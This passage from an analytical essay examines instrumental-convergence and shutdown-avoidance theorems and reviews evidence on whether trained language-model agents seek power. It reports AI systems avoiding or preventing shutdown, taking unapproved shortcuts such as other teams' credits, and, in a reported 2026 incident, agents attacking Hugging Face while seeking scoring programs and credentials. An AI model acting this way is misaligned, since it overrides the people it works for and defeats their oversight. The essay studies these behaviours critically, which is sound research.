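3. So the system has a tendency to avoid shutdown.
4. Nothing else in the system or its surroundings outweighs this tendency.
5. So the system will avoid shutdown when it can.

Gallow helps clarify the mechanism in premise 1. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. In a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. But when she has three or more options, or when her choices lead to further choices, he finds that she is more likely to prefer some options than others. She tends towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later.

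We saw the tendency towards more choices at the junction. Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, and Sia can take today's or wait for tomorrow's. If she commits to a plan at the start, four of the five plans begin with waiting. If she instead decides day by day and correctly foresees what she will do later, she waits unless today's prize is better than the other four. If her desires for the prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, she waits with probability 4/5 in both cases.

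This isn't a tendency to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. We can calculate a simplified version for a robot. It can settle in one safe end state, or accept a 1-in-6 chance of destruction and, if it survives, settle in the best of ten other end states. Suppose all twelve possible outcomes, including destruction, have independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1. The safe reward is then lower than the expected value of the gamble with probability

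(1/6 × 1/2) + (5/6 × 10/11) ≈ 0.84

So for 84% of reward functions, the robot should risk destruction to have more options. Whether an agent like this avoids shutdown depends on how shutdown affects its options. If it expects engineers to restart it with better tools, it may have more options after a shutdown than before.

The tendency to leave less to chance could also favour shutdown. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is less likely to be extreme than the value of a certain outcome. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of several acts, but also more likely to be the worst. Gallow points out that if Sia would be a novel and disruptive presence, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it. The theorems don't separate this effect from the effect of having more choices, so anyone applying them to a real system has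 to consider both.

Thorstad has a different objection to premise 1. He requires a threat to be durable, meaning that engineers can't easily remove it, and he describes a fix that seems to remove this one. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the robot can reach 98 lasting states in Dreamland, while A and B are still the only ones on the right. With independent rewards and γ close to 1, the best of the 100 is in Dreamland with probability 0.98. If the counting argument is a guide to how real agents behave, engineers could make them harmless by giving them access to Dreamland.

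The obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he thinks anyone who makes it gives up the counting argument by admitting that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does. That goes a little too far, because a defender can still count the outcomes that the agent values differently, and there are plausibly more of those outside Dreamland than inside. But drawing an MDP can't show us which outcomes a particular system values differently, so this defence of premise 1 makes premise 2 harder to establish.

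In support of premise 2, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different training rewards would give it different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change her priorities. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved. He is right, but Mäki's account doesn't require a proof. The speculation is a hypothesis about the target system, and researchers can look for evidence of it. They would have to find a planner that compares outcomes, and also show that the system knows people can shut it down and treats shutdown as closing off outcomes it prefers.

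Even if premise 2 is true, something may outweigh the tendency. Thorstad's amorality challenge is most relevant here, because it objects that many of the theorems are about agents with no substantial moral understanding or motivation. A system that cared even moderately about people might accept shutdown even though it would lose options, just as Thorstad helps an old lady when he could spend the time in other ways. This doesn't count against step 3, because a system can have a tendency that something else outweighs, but it does mean that we can't predict shutdown avoidance from the mechanism alone.

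Tarsney considers agents that simply dislike seeking power. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider it as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so the possibility of an aversion needn't change which choice is more likely. This is a fair answer for an unknown agent, but it doesn't help with premise 4, which is about a particular system whose engineers may have worked hard to give it such an aversion.

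A system that protects its goals has a further reason to resist shutdown, because engineers sometimes shut a system down to change its goals. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will lead her to choose a. She may care whether her desires change as well as what she gets, so choosing a with new desires counts as a third outcome. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of the other two. When her desires for the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her current desires with probability 2/3, for the same reason that the robot turns right. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

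### From avoiding shutdown to seeking power

Thorstad also objects to premise shifting, in which someone proves one claim and then relies on another. If the theorems apply to real systems, they can support the claim that an agent already set on disempowering humanity would resist our attempts to switch it off. They don't show that an agent would want to disempower us, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in Turner's sense.

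Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal policies tend to take resources from other agents, so this objection applies mainly to people who cite them for more than they proved. It is also unclear whether keeping options open requires removing people. Gallow notes that a future without us might contain fewer choices, because other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions. He adds that a bias towards an act needn't make the act likely. People asked to pick a number up to one billion may favour 500,000,000 over 456,034, but are still unlikely to pick it. The strength of the desire for power matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without wiping out all their rivals because they may also care somewhat about people elsewhere.

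Tarsney offers the best reply on behalf of those who fear power-seeking. He models an agent's position as a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position, and would accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

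Tarsney thinks survival fits this pattern with a little idealization, because an agent that survives could do nothing and so get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. The idealization may matter, because an agent might care whether it is destroyed or merely idle. These would then be different outcomes, and neither position would include the other. Tarsney also has a result for cases where one set contains only a relabelled copy of the other, like the copies in Turner's theorems. In these cases, the random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely.

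Most real choices open some options and close others, and for such choices no ranking by power predicts in every case what a random agent will probably do. A version of Tarsney's proof with three outcomes shows why. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the others at probability 1/2 each. In position Y, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

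| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility in X | Expected utility in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that likes two of the outcomes wants to be able to avoid the third, so it prefers X. An agent that likes only one wants to make that one more likely, so it prefers Y. If we treat all outcomes alike, we still can't tell which kind of agent we have, so without knowing its goals we can't say which position it will probably choose.

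This problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting that much power, unless they would have to give up a great deal to try or their prospects are already very good without it. It may predict little in a world where many agents compete and none can hope for absolute power. This partly answers the charge of premise shifting, but it makes the conclusion depend on how capable AI systems will become relative to everyone else, an empirical question that the mathematics doesn't cover.

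Even absolute power in this sense needn't come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves it to others to work out when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

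### Arguing from a minimal model

Grüne-Yanoff's account requires neither a credible world nor evidence that a mechanism operates in the target, but it does require somebody to be wrong about what is possible:

1. Some people are confident that a machine will avoid shutdown only if someone has built a survival drive into it.
2. The theorems present a relevant possibility in which agents avoid shutdown without a survival drive.
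3. Anyone who learns of a relevant possibility that contradicts an impossibility hypothesis should become less confident in the hypothesis.
4. So these people should become less confident that shutdown avoidance requires a built-in survival drive.

A public debate from 2019 supports premise 1. In the *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", two well-known scientists, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, defended a view close to the impossibility hypothesis. They argued that the survival instinct and the urge to dominate are products of evolution, and that AI systems, which did not evolve, have no reason to share them unless people build them in.

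The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied on Facebook, where LeCun had shared the article. He described a small MDP in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the person first. The optimal policy does so, although the reward function doesn't include survival or power. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point.

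LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that engineers could add further terms to the objective if it misbehaved. He was arguing that competent people wouldn't build the robot in Russell's example, which doesn't defend the claim that a machine needs a built-in survival drive to protect itself. So at least one prominent defender of the hypothesis didn't hold its strict form very firmly.

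The exchange also suggests that nobody needed the theorems to refute it, because a single example contradicts a claim that something can't happen without a survival drive. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off on the way, and disabling the switch takes one extra time step. With γ = 0.999, and ignoring the discounting common to both routes, disabling the switch is worth 0.999 and leaving it alone is worth 0.99. Russell's slogan that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead makes the same point without arithmetic, as did Omohundro's argument.

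The theorems add something to the coffee example, because a critic could accept the example and reply that it is a freak case, dependent on an unusual objective. That is a different impossibility hypothesis, and refuting it takes more than a single example. The theorems refute it, at least for the environments they cover, because they apply to most rearrangements of any reward function. They don't quite answer LeCun, because he was talking about the objectives that sensible people would write, with safeguards included, and the theorems give those objectives no special weight.

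Premise 2 also depends on whether the possibility is relevant to machines that people train. The theorems are about optimal policies, so someone could still claim that no *trained* agent avoids interruption without a built-in drive. The off-switch gridworld is better evidence against that claim than any of the theorems, because A2C learned to disable the interruption without any reward for survival.

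Most of Thorstad's challenges don't affect this argument. An agent could still avoid shutdown without a survival drive even if designers choose goals carefully, the agent has moral motives in most cases, and engineers find an easy fix. Premise shifting is the exception, because it would be a mistake to conclude that this will probably happen just because it can. Anyone who felt safe because they believed drives have to be installed one by one has lost that reason, but the argument doesn't show how often trained systems behave this way.

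Of the three arguments, only this one is complete without further evidence about trained systems.

| Account | What someone must show | Strongest conclusion it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Credible worlds | Training could about as easily have given a system any rearrangement of its goals, and a highly capable agent with such goals could really come out of training | We have some reason to expect that trained systems will tend to avoid shutdown |
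| Isolation | A particular system chooses by comparing outcomes and treats shutdown as closing off ones it prefers | That system has a tendency to avoid shutdown, and it will do so when it can if nothing outweighs the tendency |
| Minimal model | Someone believes that shutdown avoidance requires a survival drive or an unusual goal, for a reason that the theorems undermine | An agent can avoid shutdown without a built-in survival drive, and its goal needn't be unusual |

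## Evidence on whether trained systems meet the arguments' premises

The arguments from a credible world and from an isolated mechanism both need evidence that trained systems choose as if they had stable goals, and that these goals are not simply the ones their designers selected. They also need evidence that the systems take useful intermediate steps because those steps serve a goal. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such evidence mainly in large language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, and developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools that let it act, such as a command line.

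### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, an outcome x has an average utility μ(x) with a variance of σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

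Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, a language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Utilities can't reproduce a model's choices well if its preferences often form cycles, with x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

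Another of their tests is closer to the theorems. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. Suppose one starting state leads to the good ending with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. Someone who cares only about the endings, and values the good one at 1 and the other at 0, should value the starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it probably wasn't an accident of the method.

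These results mostly concern the preferences models state when asked. A model that had learned to imitate a consistent person's writing might rank outcomes just as coherently, even if the ranking had no effect on anything else it did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives some support to this worry. It replicates the coherent rankings in seven newer models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

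*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from its choices between actions with uncertain results. The estimated preferences describe the model's later behavior substantially better than its stated preferences do. This is better evidence of goals that guide action, but these are goals within a particular task, and the theorems need a ranking that carries over to new situations.

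In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models judge what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $10. The models' judgments were inconsistent enough in this respect to suggest that no single utility function can summarize them faithfully. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the inconsistency may lie in the estimates rather than in any preferences of their own.

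A model can also have a consistent ranking and make little effort to get what it ranks highest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the goal is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model's towers average 17, its score is 2/3. The researchers estimated what a model could do from its performance on separate subtasks, so a model with weak abilities would still score 1 if it used them fully.

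"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with simulated blocks. On two of the tasks no model appeared fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough to leave some doubt. Models could measure a block repeatedly to reduce the error, but they took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. A prompt to "really go for it" improved performance, but not to the level expected of a fully goal-directed model. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait.

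A model that settles for a rough measurement resembles the robot that accepts any choice within ε of the best. If its tolerance is large enough, the theorems no longer determine what it will do. But developers may have trained these models to finish quickly and keep answers short. If so, a low score reflects a competing goal rather than weak pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of goals in the prompt. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so current agents may not show the same weakness.

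### Do designers select these preferences?

The agent in CoinRun acquired a goal nobody intended, although its reward was correct. Mazeika and colleagues report that language models have preferences their developers probably did not want either. They estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

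The exact exchange rates depend heavily on the method. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in a country. If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a). When a is 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one. When a is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 gives the same rate. A model whose utilities change little with the number of lives can therefore appear to have an extreme exchange rate because of a slight preference for one country.

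These preferences are not random, even if designers didn't select them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. Larger models also tended to give low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, while non-coercive power was moderately attractive to models of all sizes. These findings count against the version of the credible-world argument in which training could about as easily have produced any rearrangement of a system's goals.

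One contrary result is that larger models assigned less utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. We would expect this of an agent that protects its goals, but the researchers note that it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

Testing one model at several stages of training shows more directly what training does. He and colleagues (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, to compare models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. Different models usually differ in more than their training method, so differences in their results are hard to attribute to that method. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead ran the tasks on 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released versions from throughout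 its training.

This model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained reasoning that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, such as reasoning about deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. It found this in 25.0% of responses after the example answers and 38.2% after the pairs. The share peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, at step 200, and fell to 11.8% by the end.

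Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Between the end of the first stage and the finished model, 13 tasks lost the label and three gained it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The peak is less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% at the end.

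The result counts against the simple expectation that more reinforcement learning leads to more instrumental reasoning, at least for this model. But the researchers limited every response to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so some responses from later in training may have been cut off before they included anything the judge would have labelled.

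### Do agents take instrumental steps because they are useful?

A label on a piece of text doesn't show what a model would do or why. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that add a short sentence encouraging or discouraging instrumental behaviour to each InstrumentalEval prompt. The choice of sentence changed the rate of responses labelled instrumental by about 79 percentage points in one 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and by about 35 points in a model of the same size without that training. A score on this benchmark may therefore depend largely on how a model interprets the prompt.

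Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, looked at actions instead. They gave agents seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can cut back services and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. A program checked what the agent had done, so nobody had to interpret its reasoning.

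Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and the rate for the other eight models was about 2%. Telling agents that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in the 210 runs under that condition.

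This is some of the best evidence that agents take such steps because they are useful, since the shortcut became more common when the task couldn't be completed without it. But an agent that tried one route after another until something worked would show the same pattern. Unlike the agents in the theorems, it wouldn't need to compare outcomes in advance. The shortcuts also served the task the agent had been given, so they are not evidence of a further goal.

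Two of the other conditions come closer to separating these explanations. The agent has permission to take the shortcut in both, but the shortcut helps with the task in only one. If agents take it more often when it helps, permission can't explain the difference. But they might still have learned that certain actions tend to complete tasks, without working out what else those actions would make possible.

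### Inferring the mechanism from the behaviour

Under Sugden's abduction schema, if an agent acquires access or avoids shutdown, we would infer that the mechanism in the theorems is at work. This inference is weak if other causes of the behavior are common, as is the inference from a segregated city to mild preferences for similar neighbors.

Ambiguous instructions are one such cause. In some experiments, language models have prevented a shutdown after being told to allow it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) observe that the models in such experiments often have conflicting instructions, for example to give as many correct answers as possible and to shut down. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one where a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, its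 wavering over shutdown has nothing to do with survival. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that follow-up work attributes much of the shutdown result to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording.

Language models may also scheme in experiments because they are imitating the human writing they learned from, which includes a great deal about deceiving others and gaining power. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Many experiments place the model in an elaborate fictional scenario, so the result may show only that it can continue the story. An agent that acts out a story with real tools can still do real damage, but it would not be keeping its options open for the reason given in the theorems.

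Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, draw their standards of evidence from research in the 1960s and 1970s on teaching sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. By their standards, AI researchers should count how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions, state in advance what would count as evidence, and avoid words like "pretending" when a simpler description fits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly calls the current evidence of deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal.

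A third possibility is that training has rewarded agents for completing tasks, and they have learned to do whatever gets a task marked as complete. This is hard to separate from the mechanism in the theorems, as an incident in July 2026 shows. About 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines the agents' apparent motives, based largely on their chains of thought, the text they produced while working out what to do.

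Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 of those that joined when participation was growing fastest. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Finding out about, or gaining access to, the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
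| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Ambiguous instructions don't explain this well, because METR found that agents often recognized the attack as outside their task. The interest in the scoring program fits a learned drive to get tasks marked as complete. The interest in infrastructure and credentials is closer to what the theorems describe, especially because METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. But a quarter of the agents were following another agent's assignment, and an agent trained on hacking tasks may seek credentials because doing so has often helped it succeed.

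Some agents also risked or gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. One that thought it had already spoiled its chances reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This behavior is evidence against a simple drive to survive. It is compatible with comparing outcomes, since an agent that can no longer reach its own goal has little to lose by stopping, but it is also compatible with a habit of cooperating with whoever asks.

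METR didn't have time to check the motive labels carefully, and a chain of thought isn't always a faithful record of what produced an action. METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings can't settle whether the agents were comparing outcomes or repeating what training had rewarded.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the mechanism more directly by varying how many outcomes an agent can reach while keeping its instructions the same. Suppose an agent has finished its assigned task and is allowed either to end its session or to continue. It can always see a list of ten small projects. If it ends the session, one particular project goes ahead, while continuing lets it choose one of k others, with the rest unavailable. The researchers already know how the agent ranks the projects from choices like those in Mazeika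 and colleagues' experiments, but with real consequences.

They then assign projects to the two options at random. This removes the counting argument's most doubtful assumption, that the agent's goals are random. Whatever the agent's ranking, its favourite among the k + 1 available projects is equally likely to be any of them. An agent that always picks the option leading to its favourite will continue with probability k/(k + 1), which is 50% when k is 1, 75% when k is 3 and 90% when k is 9. If it follows its ranking only 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the figures are 50%, 65% and 74%. A liking or dislike for ending the session would move the figure for k = 1 away from 50%.

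The other explanations lead us to expect different results:

| Explanation | Effect of making more projects available | Change that should matter instead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes | Continues more often | None |
| Ambiguous instructions | None | Stating clearly which instruction has priority |
| Imitating stories about machines that resist shutdown | None | Describing the same choice without mentioning shutdown |
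| Learned drive to complete tasks | None, since the assigned task is finished | Leaving the assigned task unfinished |

The researchers should also reverse the arrangement, so that ending the session leaves k projects to choose from and continuing leaves only one. An agent that compares outcomes should then end the session more often as k grows, while one that imitates stories about rebellious machines should still tend to continue.

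A general habit of keeping options open, perhaps learned from the advice people give each other, would produce the same pattern in both arrangements. To detect the habit, the researchers would have to look at the trials in which the agent's favourite project is alone on one side. An agent with the habit would still choose the larger set, while an agent that compares outcomes would choose its favourite. When k is 9, the favourite is alone in only one trial out of ten, so the experiment would need several hundred trials to tell the two kinds of agent apart.
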